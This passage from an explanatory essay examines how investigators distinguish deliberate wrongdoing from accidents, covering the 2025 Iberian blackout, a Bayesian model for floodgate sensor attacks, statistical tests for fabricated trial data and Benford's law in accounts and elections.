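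The explanation depends on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can hold the voltage down by absorbing it. If a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises, and other generators may then disconnect to prevent damage.

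Spain's grid had several weaknesses that morning. A power station due to help control the voltage had broken down the previous afternoon, and Red Eléctrica had not replaced it for the middle of the day. At 12:03 the voltage began to swing, by more than 30 kilovolts at two substations, and the Spanish committee traced this to unusual behaviour at one installation. Another swing followed at 12:19. Red Eléctrica stopped the swings by connecting more lines and cutting exports to France, but both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. It called up another power station in the south, which needed an hour and a half to start.

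The briefing on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts (MW) of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
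| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Nine seconds later, Spain and Portugal had no voltage. The grid had lost about 2,000 MW of generation in 20 seconds, all of it in Spain, and each loss pushed the voltage higher. Many wind and solar plants were set to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, and some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. Staff had to connect the shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Many generators also had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid.

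These conditions could combine without any person or company acting maliciously, and the voltage had already been unstable on several earlier days that year. In October 2025 Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said that nothing in the association's findings suggested a cyberattack (Insurance Journal, 2025). The causes listed on ENTSO-E's page *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) are all problems with voltage control, oscillations and generator behaviour.

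The reconstruction is less informative about why particular machines behaved as they did. A sudden drop in a solar plant's output has the same effect on the voltage whether the owner reacted to a low price, the software had a bug or an intruder sent a command. In June 2025 the security blog Reversemode (2025) published an analysis of readings from thousands of Spanish solar inverters (the devices that connect solar panels to the grid) and argued that their possible link to the voltage swings needed more investigation with such causes in mind. Only the records of the inverters and their control centres could show which cause was responsible. ENTSO-E's explanation of how the voltage rose would not by itself rule out an intruder having started the rise, but together with the digital search it makes an attack very unlikely.

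### Logs, malware, witnesses and physics

The evidence that settled these cases differed in how many innocent explanations it had. There is almost no innocent explanation for a program written to take over one model of safety controller. Finding ordinary malware in a large plant after a breakdown is weaker evidence of an attack, because the malware may have been there all along and been noticed only when someone investigated. Petro Rabigh's network was full of it. Triton could explain the shutdown because it was written for the controllers that had tripped, and a failed check on their code could trip them.

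Logs can show which account did something and where the connection came from, but not who was using the account or why. The Illinois log was accurate, but people still drew the wrong conclusion from it. Logs can also be lost. At Petro Rabigh, the June evidence was lost when someone cut the power, and in August the attackers deleted files. Most industrial plants have nothing as strict as PeerReview, but sending a copy of every log entry to a separate computer would give some of the same protection.

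A clean log is stronger evidence against an attack when an attack would have been more likely to leave a trace. Suppose investigators think there is a 5% chance that a blackout was an attack, and their search would find traces of 90% of attacks. If they find nothing, the probability of an attack falls to about 0.5%. If half the companies kept poor records and the search would find only half of all attacks, it falls to about 2.6%.

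A witness can settle in minutes a question that weeks of searching logs may not. Mimlitz had an interest in clearing himself, but investigators could check his story against the date of the login and with the person who had phoned him. Oldsmar's city manager was mostly passing on what he understood the FBI to have concluded, which the public cannot check.

A physical cause can explain a failure without an attack, as it did for the worn-out pump, and the absence of one can suggest an attack. In August 2017, the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh shut equipment down when conditions in the plant seemed normal, and the lack of a physical cause was one of the few early clues.

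### A calculation for floodgates

In *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures*, Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2021) tried to build this kind of reasoning into a tool that an operator could use during an incident. They considered a floodgate in the Netherlands whose sensor reports the wrong water level. Opening the gate at the wrong time may flood land, and closing it at the wrong time holds up ships.

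A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain facts with arrows between those that affect each other, together with probabilities for each arrow. This one has three layers. In the middle is the cause of the wrong readings, which is either an attack or an accidental failure. Above it are *contributory factors*, which are facts about the sensor and its surroundings that make one cause more likely. Five favour an attack:

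- easy physical access to the sensor or its cable
- no check on whether someone has altered the data
- easy access through a network
- software in the sensor
- no updates to that software

Three factors make an accident more likely: poor maintenance, no shielding against electromagnetic interference, and a location exposed to hazards such as severe weather, passing ships, or algae and shellfish growth. Nine *observations* appear below the cause. An operator can make these after noticing the problem, for example by checking whether a backup sensor is also wrong, whether there is suspicious network traffic, whether the cable has deteriorated, and whether cleaning the sensor corrects its readings.

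Eight factors that can each be present or absent have 256 combinations, too many to ask experts about one by one. Chockalingam and colleagues used a method called a DeMorgan model, which needs only nine numbers:

P(attack) = [1 − (1 − *v*₀)(1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…] × (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)…

Each *v* is the probability of an attack when only that attack-favouring factor is present, and *v*₀ covers anything missing from the list. Each *d* is the fraction by which an accident-favouring factor reduces the probability of an attack. The formula includes only the factors that are present. As an invented example, suppose *v*₀ is 0.1, easy physical access has a *v* of 0.3, and easy network access has a *v* of 0.5. The bracket is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.685. If poor maintenance has a *d* of 0.6, the probability of an attack is 0.685 × 0.4, or about 27%.

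Ten Dutch experts in the safety or security of water systems supplied the real numbers, and Chockalingam and colleagues took the average. The same group later described the method for collecting such estimates more fully in *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks* (2023). Most of the numbers are secret because they concern real floodgates, but the 2021 paper gives some of the results. All of these have the five attack-favouring factors present:

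| Poor maintenance | No shielding | Exposed location | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 97% |
| No | Yes | No | 38% |
| Yes | No | No | 24% |
| No | No | Yes | 24% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 6% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2% |

In the table, missing shielding multiplies the probability of an attack by 38/97, or about 0.39. Poor maintenance and an exposed location each multiply it by about 0.25. With all three factors present, the probability is 0.97 × 0.39 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 2%, as shown in the last row.

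Chockalingam and colleagues demonstrated the network with two imagined incidents. In one, unauthorised people could easily reach the sensor or its cable, maintenance was good, the location was sheltered, and the backup sensor was also wrong. The network gave an attack as the more likely cause. If the other four factors that favour an attack are also present, the table puts the probability of an attack at 97% with shielding and 38% without, before the operator checks the backup sensor.

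The next step is to update these probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the backup sensor's reading. The experts' figures for the backup are not public, so this example assumes that it is also wrong in 60% of attacks and 20% of accidents, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the backup is wrong, the odds of an attack for the unshielded sensor go from 38 to 62 to 114 to 62, which raises the probability from 38% to 65%. For the shielded sensor, the probability rises from 97% to 99%. If the backup is right, the likelihood ratio is 40/80, and the probability for the unshielded sensor falls to about 23%.

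In the other incident, outsiders could not easily reach the sensor. Maintenance was poor, the location was prone to fouling, the cable had deteriorated, and cleaning the sensor corrected its readings. From this evidence, the network calculated that a technical failure was more likely than an attack.

### Experts who had seen few attacks

Both verdicts are sensible, but Chockalingam and colleagues wrote the incidents to illustrate the network, so the right answers were fairly obvious. Five experts reviewed the diagram and suggested no changes. The ten who supplied probabilities mostly gave similar answers on the five variables for which the paper shows the spread. Nobody tried the network on a working floodgate or a test installation, so nobody has measured how often it is right. Chockalingam and colleagues acknowledge that such a trial would also help show how far operators should trust it.

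The main thing missing is data on real attacks. The organisation that looks after Dutch flood defences, and its suppliers, said they had experienced few or no cyberattacks and could not share details of any. Reports of technical failures existed but were also confidential. The experts' agreement is weak support for the attack figures, because experts who have never seen an attack may agree because they share the same assumptions.

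The 97% is hard to reconcile with so few attacks. It applies before the operator has made any observations, and rests entirely on the sensor being easy to attack and well protected from ordinary hazards. If 1 in 1,000 wrong readings from such sensors came from an attack, the contributory factors would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 32,000 to justify the 97%. The researchers told the experts to assume a "substantial" threat, which may have raised their estimates. But a sensor being easy to attack is poor evidence that someone attacked it, and well-maintained electronics also fail. At Oldsmar, outdated software and leaked passwords made an attack look more likely than it probably was.

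The network also treats the observations as independent once the cause is known. But a lightning strike could disturb the backup sensor and several other components at once, and the network would count each disturbance as separate evidence of an attack. Whether traffic counts as "suspicious" also depends on the operator's judgment. An operator in Illinois would have entered "yes" for the login from Russia, though a phone call would have shown that the correct answer was "no".

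Chockalingam and colleagues suggest that exercises in which one team attacks a test plant and another defends it could supply better estimates. The Singapore University of Technology and Design runs such an event on a small water treatment plant, although its equipment differs from a Dutch floodgate's. These exercises could also show how attackers behave when they know which observations the operator will make. For example, an attacker watching the floodgate could stop falsifying the readings as soon as a technician cleaned the sensor, and the operator would record a successful repair.

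## Invented data in medicine and psychology

People who look for invented data in scientific papers have more cases to learn from than the experts who advised on the floodgates, who had almost no real attacks to study. Journals have retracted many papers by known fabricators, and investigators have sometimes obtained the spreadsheets behind them. But they still have to tell deliberate acts from accidents, because a strange number in a paper may be an invention, a typing error or the result of a badly run study.

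### Why invented numbers look wrong

People who invent a medical trial usually want its groups of patients to look comparable, and they tend to make them too similar. Suppose a real trial splits 200 people at random into two groups of 100, and their ages have a standard deviation of 12 years. The gap between the two average ages will exceed 3.3 years in about 1 trial in 20 and will be smaller than 0.3 years in about 1 in 7, so a gap that small is unremarkable. But the probability that random groups match that closely on every one of ten unrelated measurements is about 1 in 340 million.

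In *Just post it*, the psychologist Uri Simonsohn (2012) argued that a forger needs to know what the real measurements would look like and how much they would vary by chance. Most people underestimate this variation. When asked to imagine four coin tosses, they rarely imagine four heads or four tails, although a real coin lands the same way all four times in one out of eight attempts.

Forgers also tend to forget how measurements relate to each other. Data Colada, a blog that Simonsohn runs with two colleagues, describes the spreadsheet behind a retracted psychology paper. According to the paper, people rated their emotions in whole numbers from 0 to 10, but the spreadsheet contained decimals and negative numbers. People who feel ashamed usually feel embarrassed too, yet in this spreadsheet the two ratings had a correlation of −0.27, meaning that one tended to fall as the other rose. Someone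 who makes up one column at a time can give each a believable average and still leave out the links between them. A researcher can also break these links by accident, for instance by sorting one column without the others.

### A mean that no answers could produce

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised a check called GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". It needs only a mean and the number of people it was calculated from. If 28 people each give a whole-number answer, their answers add up to a whole number, and the mean is that total divided by 28. A total of 145 gives 5.18 after rounding, and 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so a paper that reports that mean must contain a mistake.

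The test works best on small groups. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings after the decimal point can occur, so a mean typed at random would fail 72% of the time. With 75 people it would fail only 25% of the time, although six random means would all pass in only about 18% of cases. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal mean is possible. The reader also has to know what the researchers averaged. If each of the 28 people answered three questions, there are 84 answers, and a total of 436 gives a mean that rounds to 5.19, which is impossible with one answer per person.

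Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in three leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several. They requested the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems, and for nine they received either the data or enough information to check it. All nine articles contained real errors, and three needed extensive corrections.

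The causes that Brown and Heathers could trace were all mistakes. Several authors had misreported how many people took part, and one had used a spreadsheet formula that counted one group's average as a participant in the next group. But the nine authors who shared their data may have had less to hide than the five who refused and the four who promised it but never sent it.

An impossible mean, like two conflicting signatures from an Ethereum validator, proves that something went wrong but doesn't show why. It is also weak evidence of fraud, because honest papers so often report impossible means. If half of honest papers do, an invented paper is at most twice as likely as an honest one to report an impossible mean (a likelihood ratio of 2), even if every invented paper does.

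### Carlisle's test of randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by lot. The published paper normally has a table of *baseline* measurements, such as age and weight, taken before treatment. Because the lots alone determined who went into which group, any baseline difference between the groups must be due to chance. The trial's design therefore supplies the null model for these tables, whereas the statisticians in the de Berk case had to argue about how often incidents happen to an innocent nurse.

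John Carlisle, an anaesthetist in Torquay, England, built a test on this. For each measurement, he works out a p-value from the means, standard deviations and group sizes. A value near 1 means that the groups are nearly identical, and a value near 0 means that they are very different. In properly randomised trials, all values between 0 and 1 should be equally common. Carlisle then combines the values with Stouffer's formula:

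*Z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₖ) / √*k*

Here *k* is the number of measurements, and each *z* is the point on the standard bell curve where the area to the left equals the corresponding p-value. *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs* (Brown, 2017) gives an example with p-values of 0.95, 0.84, 0.43, 0.75 and 0.92. The *z* scores add up to about 4.54, and dividing by √5 gives 2.03. Groups this similar overall should occur by chance about 2% of the time. If the table has five more measurements with p-values between 0.78 and 0.87, the probability falls to 0.2%, though none of the ten values is striking alone.

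In 2012 Carlisle analysed 168 trials that Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, had published over two decades. He compared 33 variables with what chance would produce, and 28 did not fit, with probabilities ranging from 1 in 25 to less than 1 in 10³³. An investigation followed, and journals have now retracted 172 of Fujii's papers, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026). The Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* reports that Carlisle's method also exposed fabricated data in work by a group led by Schietroma. The World Health Organization had relied on those papers for its guidelines on giving extra oxygen during surgery, and has since revised the guidelines.

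Fujii's case suited the test unusually well because he had published so many trials. Carlisle next applied the test more generally. In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), he examined 5,087 trials from eight journals, including 72 trials that had already been retracted. He looked for combined p-values within 0.05 of either 0 or 1, which chance should produce in 10% of trials.

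| | Retracted trials (72) | Other trials (5,015) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.05 of 0 or 1 | 31 (43%) | 763 (15.2%) | 2.8 |
| Beyond a threshold of 1 in 10,000 | 8 (11%) | 82 (1.6%) | 6.8 |

The ratios in the last column are modest, and the stricter threshold misses most of the retracted trials. Seven of the eight it caught were Fujii's. These figures are only rough estimates of the test's likelihood ratios, because retraction is a poor guide to which trials were false. Journals had withdrawn some of the 72 retracted trials for reasons such as missing ethical approval, and some of the other trials probably contained undiscovered fraud. Baseline tables in the two general medical journals were just as abnormal as those in the six anaesthetic journals, yet the anaesthetic journals had retracted trials at about four times the rate, perhaps partly because people had looked harder at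 their trials.

Among the trials that nobody had retracted, 43 had probabilities below 1 in 10¹⁵. Chance cannot explain these, but that still leaves mistakes.

### Honest trials that fail

Stouffer's formula assumes that the measurements are independent, but measurements of patients often aren't. Tall people tend to be heavy, for example. If a trial's p-value for weight happens to be 0.95, and its table reports the same information ten times under different names, the formula turns a 1 in 20 coincidence into one of about 1 in 10 million. Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, simulated properly randomised trials and found that even moderate correlation could greatly increase the number of false alarms.

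Brown found a real example near the top of Carlisle's list for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A trial in children with hepatitis B reported three liver scores, and the test gave a probability of 0.00002. One of the scores was the sum of the other two. Without it, the probability rose to 0.001, and the remaining two scores were probably related too. Carlisle had noted the correlation in his spreadsheet but had not adjusted for it.

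Rounding can also distort the test's result. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients both have a reported average age of 45, with a standard deviation of 12 years. If those averages were exact, the p-value would be 1. But the true averages could be anywhere between 44.5 and 45.5, so the real p-value could be as low as 0.06. To allow for this, Carlisle also simulates trials with the rounding built in. He then uses whichever of his calculated p-values is closest to 0.5, which gives the researchers the benefit of the doubt.

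Misreported figures also cause false alarms. Papers sometimes confuse the standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ, with the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of their average and is much smaller. In a psoriasis trial that Brown checked, standard deviations had apparently been labelled as standard errors. Carlisle converted these supposed standard errors to standard deviations, which implied that the patients' ages had a standard deviation of about 80 years. With that much spread, the groups' average ages looked suspiciously alike, and the test gave a probability of 0.006. With the label corrected, it was 0.79. In an epilepsy trial, one group's average IQ seemed far too low, but changing it from 92.0 to 103.0 reproduced the p-value printed in the paper, so a typing or copying error is a plausible explanation.

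Brown also doubted that a forger would invent the epilepsy result. Someone faking a baseline table wants the groups to look comparable, and a large difference would attract a reviewer's attention. Groups that are too alike are therefore better evidence of invention than groups that are too different.

This makes the latest survey less alarming than its headline figure. Klang and Olsson applied Carlisle's method to 568 trials that entered PubMed, a database of medical papers, over 18 days in February 2022. They found that 26.2% had extreme results, compared with the 10% expected by chance, but most of these had groups that were too different. They then recalculated the results on the assumption that all the measurements within each trial were correlated:

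| Assumed correlation | Groups too alike (5% expected) | Groups too different (5% expected) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 18.3% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 13.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 8.1% |

Assuming a correlation of 0.4 between every pair of measurements removes the whole excess of trials that are too alike. Few trials would have correlations that high for every pair, so some of the excess may be real. But trials with more than seven measurements were over twice as likely to look too alike as trials with fewer, as expected if correlated measurements were causing false alarms. Confusion between standard deviations and standard errors could account for another 32 of the 149 extreme results. Rounding seemed to matter less, since trials that reported more decimal places did not have significantly different results.

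### PREDIMED

The most famous trial that Carlisle's test flagged, PREDIMED, turned out to have faulty randomisation. It was an influential Spanish trial of Mediterranean diets, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. After Carlisle surveyed 5,087 trials, the journal decided to investigate those with a probability below 0.01. PREDIMED's was below 1 in 10²¹.

The trouble was that in parts of the trial, staff had put everyone in a household or at a clinic on the same diet instead of drawing lots for each person. People who live together or attend the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so groups formed this way can differ more than groups formed by individual lots. The journal retracted the paper and published a corrected version, though some commentators thought the errors invalidated the new version too.

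PREDIMED's p-value was too small to reasonably attribute to chance, and the trial had indeed departed from proper randomisation. But fraud and faulty randomisation can both produce such a result, so even an extreme p-value does little to distinguish them. The anomalies in Fujii's work were harder to explain as a mistake because they recurred in separate trials over two decades.

Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, wrote that PREDIMED was the only case of false data he had detected up to then that was not due to deceit. This doesn't show how often the test flags honest researchers, because many of the trials it flagged in 2017 had no known explanation.

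### What the spreadsheets reveal

By 2017 Carlisle was an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia* and had begun to check every randomised trial submitted to it. A typical paper reported five baseline measurements as ten averages with their standard deviations. For some trials, he also asked for the *individual patient data*, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. A typical spreadsheet had about 4,500 cells.

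He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%), compared with 6 of the 373 without (2%). He thought 40 of the 153 were so flawed that they were worthless, and called them "zombies". The comparison is somewhat biased, because at first he requested spreadsheets mainly from authors he already suspected. From early 2019, however, the journal routinely requested spreadsheets from the seven countries that submitted the most papers. The proportion of all submissions in which he found false data then rose from 4% to 29%. Authors' honesty is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time, so most of the increase must have come from seeing the raw data.

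Carlisle looked for copied data by colouring spreadsheet cells by value, re-sorting the rows and checking for repeated sequences. In one spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns, he saw the copied blocks only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. The journal had already published that trial, after he had edited it through five revisions. In another case, three trials by the same authors contained some of the same patients with their ages, heights or weights changed, which he noticed only when he opened the three files together.

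In some trials, invented data was detectable without a spreadsheet. One trial reported 32 percentages that all came from even numbers of patients, such as 26 out of 100 and 66 out of 100. If odd and even numbers are equally likely, the chance of this is about 1 in 4 billion.

Because Carlisle had also calculated combined p-values for all 526 trials, his results give a rough measure of how well the baseline test works:

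| Baseline test | False data found | No false data found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 0.01 | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Passed | 61 | 440 | 501 |
| Total | 73 | 453 | 526 |

The test caught 16% of the trials with false data and flagged 3% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 6. Nearly half of the flagged trials had false data. But passing the test lowered the probability of false data only from 14% to 12%. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* criticises an earlier study for telling readers they could generally assume that trials of spinal treatments were genuine because the trials had passed a similar check.

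These error rates depend on Carlisle's judgement of which data were false. He knew the authors' names and workplaces, and acknowledged that this may have influenced him. He sometimes found false data only on a second or third reading, so the 440 apparently clean trials must include some that he missed. The 44% is not a rate of fraud, because his definition of false data also included wrong calculations. In two cases the journal worked with the authors to correct what seemed to be honest errors, then published the trials.

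Readers of a published paper usually have even less information to judge it by than an editor does. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, found that problematic trials each came from a single hospital or centre and tended to have fewer authors, but nothing else reliably distinguished them from the rest. Identifying them often depended on individual patient data, which is seldom available after publication. Rejection by one journal also doesn't always keep false data out of print. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data were later published, mostly in other journals.

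### Hot sauce and coloured folders

Simonsohn's investigations of two psychologists show how to test a suspicion before accusing anyone. The first concerned a 2011 paper by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, who predicted that people would behave more kindly when standing somewhere high. In one experiment, participants went up to a theatre stage, went down to the orchestra pit, or stayed on the same level. They then poured hot sauce for someone else to taste. The average amounts ranged from 40 to 86 grams, but the standard deviations were nearly identical, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

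With only 15 people in each group, a group's standard deviation would typically be off by about 4.6 grams, even if the true spread were the same in all three. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, assuming identical true spreads, which made similar standard deviations as likely as possible. They came out this close in only 1.3% of the simulations. When he included the paper's two other experiments, the figure fell to 15 in 100,000.

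Simonsohn had run this test because the numbers already looked odd to him, so selection partly explained the small probability, as it does when an investigator notices a crowded day and then tests it. He therefore checked two other papers by Sanna that he had not used to form the suspicion. One had a single small experiment, and its result was suggestive but inconclusive. In the other, the probability was below 1 in 58 billion.

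He also checked whether something about these experiments made standard deviations similar, by collecting other researchers' studies that used the same kinds of task. Their standard deviations varied much more. Finally, he compared 17 sets of results from Sanna's papers with 39 from a recent issue of a psychology journal. All 17 were below his cut-off for excessive similarity, but only 4 of the 39 were. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 10 for each set, based on published results instead of an idealised bell curve.

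Simonsohn then asked for the raw data, and the scores he received ruled out a simple printing error. He reran the simulations with these scores and got nearly the same result. The data also contained a new anomaly. In each experiment, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was almost identical in every group, although extreme scores normally vary a lot from one small group to another.

The second case was a study by Dirk Smeesters and a junior colleague. It divided 169 people into twelve groups, gave them instructions in coloured folders and tested their general knowledge. The theory predicted high scores in six groups and low scores in the other six. The six low averages ranged only from 9.07 to 9.78. With about 14 people in each group, the averages should have differed by roughly three times as much, and only 21 of 100,000 simulations were as regular as the published results. The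 individual scores were also too evenly spread, with too few people in any group getting the same score. Simonsohn found that these two signs were close to independent, with a correlation of only 0.16 in the simulations, and no simulated study showed both.

Smeesters told the university's investigators that he might have marked two questions wrongly, that some participants might have got the same hard questions right, and that he had dropped people who failed an attention check. Simonsohn worked out how each would affect the data. Wrong marking would add random variation. If participants got the same hard questions right, more of them would have the same score. Dropping careless participants would reduce the spread within groups, making the differences between group averages stand out more. Each would have made the data less regular, so none could account for what Simonsohn had found.

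Simonsohn found further evidence in another study by Smeesters, in which people had said how much they would pay for two almost identical T-shirts. In comparable studies, people favoured multiples of five dollars or euros, one of many digit habits that investigators look for, but in Smeesters' data such prices were no more common than chance would produce. Someone who would pay a lot for one shirt should also pay a lot for the other. When Simonsohn ran the study himself, the correlation between the two prices was 0.80, but in Smeesters' data it was −0.67.

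Both universities investigated, and both men resigned. Simonsohn advised others to follow the same steps, contact authors privately, give them time to respond, and report remaining suspicions only to the bodies responsible for investigating them. He suspected fraud in a third case but could not obtain the raw data, which might have confirmed the fraud or cleared the author.

### Mendel's motive

Data can also be too regular without anyone having invented them. The statistician Ronald Fisher noticed that the results of Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, were too close to Mendel's predictions. In *Fake Data*, Simonsohn (2014) puts the probability of such a close match arising by chance at 7 in 100,000, even lower than the first figure for Smeesters' study.

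Mendel's theory predicted exact proportions, such as a third of the plants having a certain trait. If an experiment gave 27%, he might have repeated it or discarded a few doubtful plants until the result was nearer 33%. This would be bad practice by modern standards, but the plants would be real, and the published figures would be too close to the theory. Smeesters' theory only required the low groups to score below the high groups. He had no reason to select results in which the low groups matched each other, and selecting results to support his theory would have made those groups look less alike.

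The comparison shows that the same regularity can have different likelihood ratios in different studies, because the innocent or less serious explanations predict different results in each. It does not prove that Mendel was honest.

### Checklists without error rates

Screening has become more systematic, but nobody has a well-established figure for how often it is right. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) published *INSPECT-SR*, a checklist for people who combine the results of many trials into medical reviews. They narrowed 76 possible checks down to 21 through trial use, expert surveys and meetings. The final list covers earlier retractions, ethical approval, implausible recruitment, copied text, implausible baseline data and impossible means.

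The reviewer decides whether the answers amount to no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns, with no set score for each level. In a trial run, 40 people used the checklist and typically took 45 minutes per study. Thirty-seven thought their judgements were reasonable, but nobody compared the judgements with a known truth. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using retractions for this comparison, because journals' decisions to retract are partly arbitrary. They also say INSPECT-SR is not a diagnostic test for fraud, because an honest error can ruin a trial just as thoroughly.

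Other reviewers have had to improvise. An older checklist called TRACT gives each trial a score, and *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction*, a 2025 review, accepted trials that scored 8 or less, a limit the review calls arbitrary. *A systematic review and meta-analysis evaluating the effect of exercise*, from 2026, used INSPECT-SR but excluded no trials because of it. This uncertainty about fraud matters a great deal to the person whose work is in question, but it may matter little to someone combining trials, since false numbers distort the combined result just as much whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

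Serious accusations therefore still depend on obtaining the records. In 2023 the blog Data Colada described evidence of fraud in four papers co-authored by the Harvard professor Francesca Gino, who denied faking data. Journals retracted the papers, and according to the blog, Harvard's investigation found direct evidence that someone had tampered with data. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, which the blog published in August 2026, presents what it calls evidence of fraud in an influential 2002 study of procrastination that other researchers had failed to replicate.

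Forgers can read about all these methods too. Someone who draws baseline measurements from a random-number generator, instead of making them up by hand, could easily pass Carlisle's test. Faking a whole spreadsheet is harder, because the forger has to reproduce habits and connections that may never have been written down, such as people's preference for round prices. Wilkinson and colleagues expect their checklist to expose or deter many more false trials than it helps to create, mainly because most forgers so far have assumed that nobody would check. They are unsure whether a forger who tried to get past the checklist, by hand or with a language model, would succeed.

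## Digit patterns in accounts and election results

Carlisle could take his null model from the design of a randomised trial, but company payments and votes are not randomised. Detecting invented numbers in them requires another model of what genuine numbers look like. The best-known candidate is Benford's law, a rule for how often each leading digit should appear. It is useful for accounts but has a poor record with elections, where tests based on how people vote and cheat have worked better.

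### Why so many numbers begin with 1

Under Benford's law, the probability that a number's first digit is *d* is

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

The law also predicts the second digit, which can be 0 and is much more evenly spread:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
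| Second | 12.0% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 9.0% | 8.8% | 8.5% |

Steady growth produces this pattern. Suppose an investment of $100 doubles every year. It takes 12 months to grow from $100 to $200, about 7 more to reach $300, and less than 2 to get from $900 to $1,000. The cycle then repeats, with 12 months between $1,000 and $2,000. Each cycle lasts about 40 months, so someone who checks the balance at a random moment has roughly a 12 in 40 chance of seeing a number that starts with 1.

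Data follow Benford's law if they spread smoothly over several powers of ten, as city populations and company sales do. Adult heights in centimetres do not follow it, because nearly all of them begin with 1.

A large company's payments often range from a few dollars to millions, so auditors can use Benford's law to choose which ones to inspect. Suppose managers can approve payments below $5,000 without a second signature. Among 10,000 payments, about 88 should begin with the digits 49. If 300 do, someone may be splitting large invoices to stay under the limit, or the company may simply pay many monthly fees of $49. The auditor can find out by reading the invoices, and a false alarm takes up only an afternoon.

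### First digits after the 2020 US election

The number of votes in a polling area rarely varies over several powers of ten. After the 2020 US presidential election, people who believed that Joe Biden had won by fraud circulated charts showing that his vote counts in cities such as Chicago did not follow Benford's law, while Donald Trump's came closer.

An honest count in a strongly Democratic city can easily produce charts like these. Suppose each precinct has 500 voters and Biden's share ranges from 60% to 98%. His counts run from 300 to 490, so all of them begin with 3 or 4. Trump's run from 10 to 200 and can begin with any digit. The charts reflected precinct size and Biden's popularity.

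More than a decade earlier, Walter Mebane, the political scientist who did most to promote digit tests for elections, had argued for testing second digits instead of first digits. Under Benford's law, second digits should average 4.187.

### The dispute over second digits

Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford’s Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, tested Mebane's proposal on 136 simulated two-candidate elections, each with 1,000 districts. They then added fraud by moving up to 30% of the loser's votes in each district to the winner. For each candidate, they checked whether the average second digit differed significantly from 4.187.

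| Simulated districts | Candidates flagged in fair elections | Candidates flagged after fraud | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 80 of 102 (78%) | 72 of 102 (71%) | 0.9 |
| Varying in size | 57 of 170 (34%) | 68 of 170 (40%) | 1.2 |

Both ratios are close to 1, and Deckert and colleagues compared the test to tossing a coin.

They also tried the second-digit test on Ukraine's presidential run-off of November 2004. The official count included 1.1 million votes for Viktor Yanukovich that had never appeared on a parallel computer system in the president's office. The Supreme Court ordered a new vote, held in December under much closer observation. Across 755 counties, the average second digit of Yanukovich's totals was 4.37 in November and 4.28 in December. With that many counties, chance typically moves the average by about 0.1, so the test could not reliably distinguish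 the fraudulent vote from the repeat.

Mebane (2011) replied in *Comment on “Benford’s Law and the Detection of Election Fraud”* that the simulation was irrelevant. The simulation drew its random quantities from bell curves, which do not generally produce the second digits that Benford's law predicts, so the test was bound to do badly. Some of the simulated districts had 10,000 or 20,000 voters, far more than any real precinct, and the Ukrainian figures were for whole counties rather than precincts.

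The objection about size is a weak defense of the test. In the simulations where district sizes varied around a realistic average of 1,000 voters, the test flagged 37% of candidates in fair elections and 44% after fraud, again a ratio of about 1.2. The objection about bell curves is stronger, because nobody showed that the simulated digits resembled those of any real election.

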